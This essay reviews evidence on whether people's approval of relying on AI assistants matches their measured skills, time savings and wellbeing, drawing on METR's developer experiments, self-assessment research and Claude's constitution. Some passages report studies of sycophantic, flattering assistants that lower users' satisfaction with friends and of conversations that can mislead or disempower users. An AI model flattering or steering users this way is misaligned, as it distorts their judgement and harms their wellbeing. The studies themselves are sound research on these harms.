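# Checking whether users' approval of relying on AI matches their skills and wellbeing

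## What does it mean to endorse relying on an AI, and why check the answer?

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that take requests in ordinary language and reply with text, code or advice. Many people now use them for tasks they once did themselves, and when researchers ask, they often say this is good for them. Researchers can compare these statements with other evidence, such as how long the work takes, how well the person does it without the assistant, and whether someone who confides in a chatbot becomes more or less lonely.

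Suppose an analyst at an insurance company has an AI assistant write all her code. She describes what she needs, runs the script and asks for a correction if it fails. She could write most of these scripts herself, though more slowly, or ask a colleague, but she is content and sees no reason to stop. This is *reliance*, which means regularly leaving a task, decision or need to an AI assistant when one could handle it alone or with other people. If she says the habit is good for her, or at least acceptable to her, that is an *endorsement*. Both terms also apply to a man who takes his worries to a chatbot each evening when he could call his brother.

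The analyst is also *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside her head to reduce the thinking or remembering that a task requires, as people do when they write a shopping list. Sendfull's *Cognitive Offloading to AI* (2026), a newsletter article, describes offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, with a downside only when the work a person gives away would have built or maintained a skill.

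The analyst could do well at building new skills and badly at maintaining old ones, or the reverse. *Skill formation* means acquiring an ability she did not have before, such as using a new programming language when her firm switches to it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this among developers learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. They were concerned with the skills people need to supervise AI, which novices may fail to pick up if the AI does the unfamiliar part. *Skill retention* means keeping an ability she already had, as a delayed test without help would show. Both differ from *unaided performance*, which is how well she does a task when the assistant is unavailable, such as during an outage. Her score on a test without the assistant is an *outcome measure*, meaning any evidence about a user other than the endorsement itself.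 Completion times and loneliness scales are also outcome measures.

### The standard in Claude's constitution

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has made users' endorsement part of its standard for how Claude should behave. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants from Claude, which it also uses in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude not to foster excessive reliance on itself when this is against a person's genuine interest. They write that acceptable forms of reliance "are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

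Askell and colleagues give an example close to the analyst's case. If someone asks for a piece of code and does not want to learn how to write it, supplying the code is fine. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. Supplying the same code can therefore be acceptable for the analyst but a disservice to a trainee who has told the assistant that she wants to learn the language. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Askell and colleagues want it to give that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

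The standard is what a person *would* endorse. An assistant in the middle of a conversation cannot wait for the analyst to think her habits over, so it has to guess. To check the guess, a researcher has to find out what she says once she has thought about it. The clause about inferred interest complicates matters because it allows evidence other than her own verdict, and the passage leaves open which of the two should prevail. Philosophers disagree about whose judgement counts in such cases.

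Elsewhere in the constitution, Askell and colleagues add a condition for information and advice. Depending on a source that one cannot check can be healthy, as with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and one's trust would change if its reliability did. The analyst's trust might fail this condition even if she is happy, because she might not notice if the assistant's code got worse without making the scripts crash.

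Askell and colleagues expected the constitution to change in important ways, but Anthropic appears not to have replaced it by late November 2026. Anthropic's announcement, last modified in October, still presents the January text as the new constitution, and the preface in the online copy of *Claude's Constitution* differs from January's only by a few small edits. The reliance passage may also have had small edits, but there is no sign of a new standard.

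A person who meets the standard gives *reflective endorsement*, which means they endorse relying on the AI, or would endorse it, after considering the relevant facts and their own goals. *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026), an interview study that drew on more than 150 coded passages, gives some idea of what this involves. The interviewees described reflecting before use, about whether AI belongs in the task at all; during use, about how far to rely on the output; and after use, when people revise their judgement in the light of experience. One interviewee said reflection begins with "questioning if a usage makes sense in this context". The analyst checks a good deal while she works, but she has not asked whether AI belongs in the task since her first month.

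### Five kinds of report

Few studies ask users whether, on reflection, they endorse relying on AI. Most record in-the-moment ratings, satisfaction, perceived benefit or later regret, which are easy to mistake for approval of the reliance itself.

When users rate an AI in the moment, they judge a single reply or conversation, often just by pressing a thumbs-up button. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined such ratings in feedback from users of Claude.ai. It looked at conversations with the potential to disempower users, meaning to lead them towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions at odds with their values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do this received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. These conversations did not necessarily cause harm, the users who gave ratings were self-selected, and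 Sharma and colleagues allow that the result could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Even so, ratings that rise in the conversations most likely to mislead people are a poor substitute for their considered opinion.

Satisfaction is broader, covering the product or experience as a whole. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) measured it with a net promoter score, a rating of how likely someone is to recommend something to others. At the first measurement, people who had set goals with a chatbot were more satisfied than people who had filled in a written questionnaire, by 0.52 standard deviations, and more satisfied than a control group, by 0.86. At the second measurement, the difference from the questionnaire group was no longer statistically significant, and the difference from the control group had shrunk to 0.32.

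Researchers often ask related questions in the same part of a survey. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) rated a language model on warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and their intention to use it in future. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) also measured willingness to use AI assistants again, with three items on a four-point scale. Its participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when their choices carried incentives. An intention to use an AI again is a prediction of one's own behaviour, and people may predict behaviour they don't approve of, as many smokers do when they expect to buy more cigarettes.

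*Perceived benefit* is a user's belief about a fact, such as time saved or learning gained, that may be a basis for endorsement. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers which kinds of work AI had opened up to them. Their answers fell into three themes: familiar work done faster (45%), work previously beyond the developer's reach (36.9%) and new kinds of work centred on building and directing AI agents (12.4%). These answers are informative about what AI made possible, but a developer can believe that AI speeds up their work and still dislike what the job has become.

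People may also regret relying on an AI after they have lived with the consequences. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and later disowned them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Using regret and similar signs in the conversation as markers, they estimated that users had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018% of 1.5 million conversations, or about one in 5,500. They regard their estimates as a likely lower bound, which is reasonable because someone who regrets a text message to a former partner has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. For the same reason, the absence of regret in a conversation is only weak evidence that the user endorses having relied on the AI.

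Getting the analyst's reflective endorsement would take more than this. She would need to know roughly how much time the assistant saves her and what she can still do without it, and to recall what she wanted from the job, including whether she ever meant to become a better programmer. The researcher would then have to ask her about the habit as a whole rather than about last Tuesday's script.

### The factual part and the value part

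When the analyst says that relying on the assistant is good for her, she is making at least two kinds of claim: factual claims, such as "it saves me time" and "I can still do this myself", and a value judgement, such as "that is worth it to me". Outcome measures can directly test the factual claims but not the value judgement. Researchers can time her work with and without the assistant to see whether she is quicker with it, and give her an exercise without it to see what she can still do. They can also check how closely her account agrees with the measurements, which psychologists call convergent validity.

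What people put into the value part is often quite concrete. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) draws on answers from 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they want from AI, and many of them wanted more time for life outside work. A worker in Colombia had been able to cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A test could show that this person's spreadsheet skills had slipped since then. It could not show that the evening was a bad exchange for them. (A company's selection of its own users' stories is no guide to how common such evenings are, but it does illustrate the kind of thing that people weigh.)

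The two parts are still connected, because the value judgement depends on what the user believes the facts are. Suppose the analyst believes that the assistant saves her five hours a week and has not weakened her skills. Timing her work then shows that it saves one hour, and in an exercise without the assistant she fails half the tasks she could do a year ago. Her endorsement was based on false beliefs, so it needs reconsidering. She may still stand by it, because she uses that hour to collect her son from school. A colleague with the same results may be appalled and cancel the subscription, and the measurements could not show that either of them is mistaken.

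Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction in defining disempowerment. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person into a factual error, such as believing that the site is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. Or the person might have the facts right but come under pressure, without noticing it, to adopt the view that economic needs override protecting the forest. Correcting the facts would help only in the first case.

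They also argue that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering, since people who can no longer navigate by the stars have GPS. On this view, a falling test score alone does not show that a user is wrong to endorse her reliance. They make an exception for skills that are integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what one values or acting on those values. Much of the analyst's coding may be like celestial navigation, nice to have but easy to do without. But if she can no longer tell a correct script from a plausible wrong one, she loses some of the means of knowing whether her reliance still serves her, so her endorsement becomes less informative just as checking it becomes more important.

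### How a sincere report can mislead

The analyst may answer honestly and still give a misleading report, most simply because she lacks the facts. She sees how her week goes when the assistant writes her code, but not how the same week would have gone if she had written it herself. If her skills fade from disuse, she sees no sign of it while the assistant is there to do the work. Outside observers have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues grade dependency from "none", where the user functions normally without access, up to "severe", where the user cannot function without the AI. Someone who leaves every line of code to an assistant could still count as "none". But neither she nor a reader of her transcripts can know whether she functions normally without it until she has to try.

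She may also want the habit to be justified. She has worked this way for a year, and her manager has come to expect the pace. If she admitted that the arrangement was bad for her, she would have to change it or carry on with something she disapproves of. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a position cognitive dissonance, and one easy way to relieve it is to decide that the habit was fine all along. Direct evidence of this among AI users seems to be scarce, so it is a possibility rather than an established pattern. Even if she does have this motive, she may still be right that the habit is good for her.

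The hardest case to detect is when the assistant has influenced the standard by which the user judges it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants spent three weeks using either a neutral assistant or a sycophantic one, which tended to flatter and agree. Those with the sycophantic assistant reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions and shifted more of their advice-seeking to the AI, though the time they spent with other people did not differ significantly. Their friends may have stayed much the same while the participants came to expect something different from them. It is also possible that conversations with friends got worse, or that participants learned something true about how well their friends listen. But if their expectations changed, a participant who says the chatbot is better company than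 her friends is judging both by a standard that the chatbot helped to set.

This kind of change leaves few traces. Sharma and colleagues found signs in the conversations they studied that users had acted on false beliefs or against their own values, but they detected no case in which a user had come to make inauthentic value judgements. There may have been none, but a person whose standard has shifted will tend to be satisfied with the new one and have no complaint to make. The analyst, used to getting finished code in thirty seconds, might come to see an afternoon spent working out a problem as a waste, though she once thought of it as the interesting part of the job. Showing her the results of a timed test would help if she only lacked facts. It would help less if she were defending a habit, and it might not help at all if her standard had shifted, since she could accept every figure and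 judge it by the new standard.

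## What would agreement between reports and measures look like?

Suppose two hundred analysts at the insurance company leave their coding to an AI assistant. A researcher asks each of them how well they could still code without it, and then tests them. Their answers will not match their scores exactly. Before concluding that the analysts are deceiving themselves, the researcher should know how closely honest self-reports usually match test scores, and which kind of match matters for the study.

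Most studies summarise the match between people's self-ratings and their scores with a correlation, written *r*. It is 1 when the two rise together exactly along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when people who rate themselves higher tend to score lower.

### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out the classic way to judge such correlations in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. In their account, every score mixes what the researcher wants to measure (the trait) with effects of the method. A score on a coding skill questionnaire, for example, partly reflects coding skill, but also how modest the person is and how they tend to use a rating scale. Measuring one trait with one method can't separate these influences, so Campbell and Fiske ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least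 two methods, and a table of all the correlations between the results.

They check the table for convergent validity, here the agreement between different methods for the same trait, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits don't correlate too highly. A test can lack discriminant validity even if it seems sound on its own. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and generally correlated better with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so there was little reason to think the test measured anything separate.

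To apply this to the analysts, suppose the researcher also asks how much time they spend in contact with friends and family, and checks this against phone records and a log of meetings. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Reported skill | Reported contact | Tested skill | Observed contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported skill** | (0.70) | | | |
| **Reported contact** | 0.45 | (0.75) | | |
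| **Tested skill** | 0.39 | 0.08 | (0.60) | |
| **Observed contact** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. A reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait in nearly the same way, such as giving the analysts two versions of the same coding test. Reliabilities should be high, because a measure that gives inconsistent results cannot agree well with any other measure.

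The 0.39 and the 0.50 are the evidence of convergent validity. Each is a correlation between what people report about a trait and an outside measure of the same trait, and each should be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than the 0.10 and the 0.08, which are correlations between different traits measured by different methods. For example, an analyst's opinion of her coding should predict her coding better than it predicts her phone records. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this requirement, though they admit it looks too obvious to need stating.

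In this company, analysts' reports about their coding correlate more strongly with their reports about their friends (0.45) than with their tested skill (0.39). This is worrying because coding and friendship are unrelated parts of life. Perhaps cheerful people give themselves good marks for everything. The outside measures support this reading, since tested skill and observed contact correlate at only 0.05. If the measures are similarly reliable, the gap between 0.45 and 0.05 roughly indicates how much the questionnaire itself contributes. Campbell and Fiske thought this sort of failure was typical of research on individual differences. In an earlier study by Campbell, officers rated their own leadership and their subordinates rated it too. For all 11 aspects of leadership, the two groups' ratings of the same aspect agreed no better than one group's ratings of different aspects did.

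Campbell and Fiske also require that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Two traits have only one relation between them, so there is no pattern to compare. General self-confidence would be a good third trait, because the matrix above can distinguish reported coding skill from reported social contact but cannot rule out that "reported skill" is mostly confidence.

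### Ranking, calibration and direction

The correlations in the matrix show whether people who score higher on one measure also tend to score higher on another. This is agreement in *ranking*, the kind psychologists report most often. It leaves out something that a user deciding whether to keep her assistant will want to know.

Suppose five analysts save 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours a week by using the assistant, but estimate that they save 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours. The correlation between the estimates and the true savings is exactly 1, although each estimate is three hours too high. A researcher could use the estimates to find out who benefits most, but it would be a mistake to use them to work out whether the subscription pays for itself, or whether the analyst who saves one hour would still think the assistant worth the trouble.

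The five analysts lack *calibration*, which is how closely the size of a person's estimate matches the true size. If they instead guessed at random but their guesses averaged three hours, the group's average would be exactly right and its ranking would be worthless. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many earlier ones), found a correlation of 0.32 between estimated and actual performance. People in the lowest quarter overestimated themselves by about 37 percentile points, while people in the highest quarter underestimated themselves by about 20. The average person in the bottom quarter is at roughly the 12th percentile, so these people placed themselves near the middle. Some of this would happen with any weak correlation, because people whose guesses carry little information about their rank will guess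 too high if they are at the bottom and too low if they are at the top. Still, a single average for "how much people overestimate" can hide large errors in both directions.

Researchers can also check whether reports and measures differ in the same direction between groups. Suppose the company trains one group of new recruits with the assistant and another without it. The recruits with the assistant rate their learning at 7 out of 10 on average and score 55% on a test without help, while the others rate their learning at 5 and score 65%. Within each group, the recruits who feel they learned most may well have the best scores, in which case ratings and scores would be positively correlated. But the group that reports learning more still has the lower average score, so anyone who chose a training method by recruits' ratings would choose the worse one.

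For someone deciding whether to rely on an AI, direction is often the most important of these, because they are choosing between two ways of doing things. Checking direction requires a comparison group, which a survey of users does not have. Checking calibration requires both answers in the same units, such as hours or the number of tasks completed. A rating from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" has no true value to compare it with, so it can be checked for ranking but hardly for calibration. When the evaluation organisation METR compared developers' estimates of the time AI had saved them with timed work, it was testing calibration and direction, which a correlation would not have measured.

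### How noise weakens a correlation

Even people who know themselves well will produce a modest correlation if the measures are noisy. An analyst may have slept badly before the test, or hesitated between "agree" and "somewhat agree". Random errors like these blur the relation between the two measures and pull the correlation towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Its size follows from a simple formula:

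observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the report × reliability of the test)

Suppose the analysts' real beliefs about their skill correlate at 0.6 with their real skill, which would be quite good self-knowledge. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and the coding test a reliability of 0.6, as in the matrix. Measurement noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of these reliabilities, √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65. The researcher will therefore observe a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39. Reading 0.39 as the two hundred analysts' self-knowledge would underestimate it, because noise in the two instruments lowers the correlation. With these instruments, even perfect self-knowledge would produce a correlation of only about 0.65.

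The formula also works in reverse, so dividing the observed correlation by 0.65 gives an estimate of the true one. This is reasonable if the errors in the report and the test are unrelated. If both are questionnaires, the same bad mood or wish to look competent can affect both. The observed correlation may then be too high, and the correction will raise it further. The correction also can't remove the error from one person's answer, so it won't help an employer who wants to know whether a particular analyst can cope with an outage.

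Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations also shrink when the people in a sample differ little on the trait. In one of their data sets, from an assessment of clinical psychologists, people rated themselves so close to the favourable end of the scale that the ratings hardly varied. The same could easily happen in a survey of people who have chosen to use an AI assistant for a year. If nine in ten say they could manage perfectly well without it, their answers vary little, which limits how strongly they can correlate with any set of test scores.

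### What is normal outside AI

Psychological research from before chatbots usually finds a weak to moderate correlation between how people rate their abilities and how they perform. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering school and university work, sport, medicine, memory and jobs, and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-rated ability and measured performance. All but one of the 22 correlations fell between 0.09 and 0.39. In the ten meta-analyses that reported results with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average only from 0.27 to 0.35. Measurement error therefore explains part of the mismatch between self-ratings and performance, but probably not most of it.

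With a correlation of 0.29, in about 59 of every 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, the one with the higher opinion of their own ability will do better on the test. That is only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance. The estimate assumes that ratings and scores both follow a bell curve.

The exceptions give some idea of when to expect closer agreement. Zell and Krizan found the lowest figure, 0.09, for reading other people's nonverbal signals, where people seldom find out whether they were right. The highest, 0.63, was for competence in a language, where a learner who asks for directions soon finds out whether the attempt worked. But that figure came from fewer than 2,500 people. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, with more than 68,500 participants, found 0.466, still well above the average for other abilities. Agreement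 was also higher for specific questions than for general ones (0.28 against 0.18), and for simple tasks than for complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). Whether people rated themselves before or after the test made almost no difference.

This is not encouraging for the analyst, because her work is complex and she gets little feedback on her own skill when the assistant does it. To test her self-knowledge fairly, a researcher should at least ask something more specific than "How good a programmer are you?" It would be better to ask whether she could write, within half an hour, a script that merges two tables of claims, and then have her try.

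Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, pooled studies in which students and trainees judged their own knowledge. The judgements correlated moderately with what people had learned (Zell and Krizan list the figure as 0.27), but more strongly with motivation and satisfaction. This remained true when the learners had practised assessing themselves and received feedback on it. Armstrong and Fukami, in a response with the same title, conclude that such ratings are better at showing how learners feel about a course than how much they learned from it. They add that the pooled data came from 41,237 learners, and that 43% of studies over the previous decade had nevertheless treated self-assessments as evidence of learning. In the matrix, this would be a failure of discriminant validity, because a question meant to measure learning works more like a measure of enjoyment.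 An assistant that makes a task pleasant could therefore raise reported learning without raising actual learning.

Even when people report plain facts about their behaviour, such as how long they spend on their phones, their reports are often inaccurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) compared such reports with records kept by devices and networks, and found a correlation of 0.38 across 66 results from 44 studies. The average estimate came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to people's estimates.

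Scores on questionnaires about "problematic" use, which cover things like loss of control, had a correlation of only 0.25 with logged use. Parry and colleagues say these questionnaires probably measure something other than the amount of use, which makes sense because a person can spend hours on a phone without distress or be miserable about forty minutes. They also warn that logs can be wrong, for example when an app running in the background is counted as use. Still, they reasonably regard logs as the better measure of how much people use their devices.

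A correlation of about 0.3 between AI users' self-rated and measured skill would match what psychologists find nearly everywhere, so it would not be evidence that AI has damaged anyone's self-knowledge. To show that, a researcher would need a similar group who work without AI and whose self-ratings follow their scores more closely. A correlation of 0.3 is still too weak to rely on, so researchers should have been cautious about self-reported skill even before people used AI.

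### Why a second questionnaire is not an independent check

Agreement between two self-reports may be only weak evidence that either is valid. Campbell and Fiske explain that agreement counts as evidence of validity to the extent that the methods are independent, just as a historian trusts two witnesses more if they have not spoken to each other. Two questions answered by the same person on the same form are barely independent. A researcher who can't afford tests may therefore learn little from finding that users who say they rely heavily on AI also say they think less carefully.

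The distortion can be large. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. The two traits are unlikely to be so closely related. The raters' general impression of each teacher had influenced their ratings of specific traits, which psychologists call a halo effect. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test had a reliability of only 0.28, and the attenuation formula raises the correlation to about 0.27, which is still far below the 0.74 between classmates' ratings of two different traits.

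This is called *shared-method bias*, and it affects one of the most widely discussed studies of AI and thinking. In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited largely through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. A single 23-question survey covered their background, use of AI tools, cognitive offloading and critical thinking. People who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, and Gerlich concludes that heavy use harms it, mainly because people offload their thinking to the tools.

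The critical thinking scores are a weaker outside check than they may appear. Gerlich describes that section as partly self-reported and partly assessed, with questions drawn from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test, and other sources. But the Halpern test has 50 items, more than twice as many as the whole survey, and most of the survey's questions used a six-point scale from "never" or "strongly disagree" to "always" or "strongly agree". Respondents who wanted to appear thoughtful could therefore underreport their AI use and overstate how carefully they evaluate sources, which would produce a negative correlation even if AI had no effect on them. Respondents who tend to agree with everything would push the correlation the other way by reporting both more AI use and more critical thinking. Without a second method, it is impossible to tell which bias was stronger.

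The study also has trouble with discriminant validity. In one of its tables, AI use and cognitive offloading correlate at 0.89, about as strongly as two versions of the same question would. If the questionnaire did not measure them separately, it makes little sense to present offloading as the step by which AI use lowers critical thinking. Another table gives this correlation as 0.72. The two tables also give different figures for the main result, the correlation between AI use and critical thinking, which is −0.49 in one and −0.68 in the other. In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) because a table on how often people engage in deep thinking had duplicated the table on critical thinking scores. The replacement still has the same figures for education and gender as the critical thinking table. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected.

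Even if its tables had no errors, a survey taken at one moment could not show that AI use came before the lower scores. Younger people in the sample used AI more and scored lower, and people with more education scored higher. People who dislike checking sources may also be quicker to adopt AI. The finding is a reason to run a better study, but the survey did not measure a loss of ability.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks the workers had done with it. For each example, the workers reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort this took compared with doing the task without AI. They mostly reported less effort. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers with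 more confidence in themselves reported more.

Because these descriptions of how the work felt are tied to particular tasks, they should be more useful than answers about AI in general. But each worker reported their own confidence, effort and critical thinking in the same survey, and nobody timed the tasks or graded the results. A worker who spends less effort on a routine summary may be neglecting it, or may be sensibly saving the effort for something harder. The survey did not test anyone's ability to think critically, so it cannot show whether that ability had changed.

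The same caution applies to wellbeing. If a user says that a chatbot has helped and then scores low on a loneliness scale, both results are self-reports. The scale is still useful because its questions usually do not mention the chatbot, so the user has less reason to defend a habit when answering them. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, and a well-made scale completed on another day is more independent than a second question about the chatbot. Records of contact with other people would be more independent still, but they would measure contact rather than loneliness.

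### Does an endorsement have to match a test at all?

One objection is that an endorsement is a judgement about relying on the assistant, while a coding test measures coding, so there is no reason why the two should correlate. Campbell and Fiske's reasoning implies that a very high correlation would be suspicious, since it would suggest that users who said "this is good for me" only meant "I am good at this". If happy users do no better on the test than unhappy ones, that does not show that anyone is mistaken.

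The objection applies to endorsement as a whole, and to studies that simply correlate satisfaction with skill. It does not apply to the factual part of an endorsement, such as the analyst's belief that she can still do the work herself, which should agree with how she does on a test. The researcher has to ask about such beliefs separately and leave the value judgement out of the comparison.

Separating users' approval of relying on AI from their beliefs about their own skills can reverse the result. An analyst might say, "I've forgotten most of my Python and I don't miss it." Her approval is high and her test score will be low, so a study that correlated the two would count her as a case of disagreement, even though she described her skills accurately. A colleague who also approves of the assistant, but insists he could go back to coding by hand tomorrow, gets the same low score. Only he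 has a false belief, and only his approval might change if he saw his score.

If a factual belief and a test still disagree, the belief may not be wrong. Campbell and Fiske list other explanations for finding no relation between two methods: neither may measure the trait properly, one may measure something else, or there may be no single trait to measure. "Being able to code without the assistant" could easily be several abilities, some of which fade more than others after a year of disuse. The colleague may be thinking of reading a script and finding the fault in it, which he still does most days, while the test required him to write one from an empty file.

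## Do people know whether AI saves them time and improves their work?

Because the analyst does not see how her week would have gone without the assistant, she has to guess how much time it saves her. She rarely does the same task both with and without it, so she has little chance to discover that her guess is wrong.

Researchers can test whether AI saves a person time by randomly choosing which tasks the person does with it. Over enough tasks, the tasks done with and without AI will be about equally hard, so the difference in average time estimates the effect of the AI.

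### Developers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 software developers. They had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and help to write. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, each about two hours long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks in total.

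Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but the 20% saving they believed they had made is far outside that range.

The same people were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, but they were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

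The "actual" times were also self-reported, so the study compared the developers' logs of time spent on each task with their general impression at the end. The logs deserve more trust because recording time spent doesn't require imagining how long the task would have taken otherwise, and METR could check many of the logs against recordings of the developers' screens.

Those recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get a solution from the AI, then discarded the changes and did the work himself. Perhaps an hour of reading and waiting feels shorter than an hour of typing, but the study did not test that.

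Wishful thinking about their own habits is probably not the main reason the developers overestimated AI's benefit. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine learning researchers to predict the result, and they expected AI to shorten the work by 39% and 38%, respectively. These outsiders had no habit of their own to defend in the experiment, yet their predictions were further off than the developers'. Optimism was also reasonable at the time, since two earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks had found that people worked 21% and 56% faster with AI. It is more surprising that the developers' belief hardly changed after weeks of experience.

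The result is specific to its setting. These developers knew their very large codebases better than any assistant of that period could, and there is moderate evidence that AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say that AI may well have sped up people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better tools might reverse the result even for these developers.

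### Why they kept using it

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that so many would do this only because they misjudged their speed, and suggest that some accepted slower work because it was easier. The interviews only partly support this. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort" and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, but a third noticed no difference in effort. Becker and colleagues list ease as one of the explanations for which their evidence is unclear.

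The developers' continued use of Cursor is hard to interpret because they believed they were 20% faster. That belief alone would be a good reason to keep using it, and so would expecting the tools to improve soon. To separate these reasons, METR would have had to tell each developer how much time they had lost and see who still wanted Cursor. Without this, the 69% rate of continued use is evidence that people liked Cursor, but only weak evidence that they would endorse relying on it if they knew how much time they had lost.

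### When the keenest users will not take part

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. By then many developers were using AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted their data.

The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first study (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR nevertheless considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, mostly because of what participants told it and which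 developers and tasks were missing from the data.

A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. One participant in the first study had already said so when it ended. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because a coin flip might bar them from using AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

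This can distort the result enough to hide a real saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, so the list takes 15.5 hours with AI instead of 20, a saving of 22.5%. If she withholds those three because she doesn't want to risk having to do them without AI, the experiment covers only the other seven, and the estimated saving is zero.

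For this reason METR regards its estimates as a probable lower bound on the true saving. That is sensible, but it depends partly on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with most, which is the kind of judgement the experiment was meant to check. In 2025 they were wrong about AI's average effect. They may still have been right about the differences between tasks, since they said AI helped most with unfamiliar work and the timings were roughly consistent with this.

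The missing developers are especially important for checking endorsements, because people who turn down paid work rather than give up their assistant presumably approve of relying on it more strongly than anyone else. Their refusal is good evidence of how much they value the assistant but little evidence that their reasons are true, and it means no one can time them working without it. A comparison of the remaining volunteers tests the approval of people who are less attached to AI. The problem will grow as people become more attached to their tools, so experiments of this type will tend to have the least information about the users who depend on AI most.

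Some of the refusals may have been about money, because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR also found that hours had become harder to count, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the agent's task took. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, among other designs.

### Later surveys and work records

METR (2026) next surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April 2026 about what AI did for their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable AI made their work, respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

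Both sets of answers could be true. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. This is much faster than building it by hand, but the dashboard was not very important, and the researcher would not have built it without AI. Similarly, the analyst might be right that she produced a set of charts in a tenth of the usual time, but wrong to conclude that she saved the other nine tenths, because she would never have spent that time on charts.

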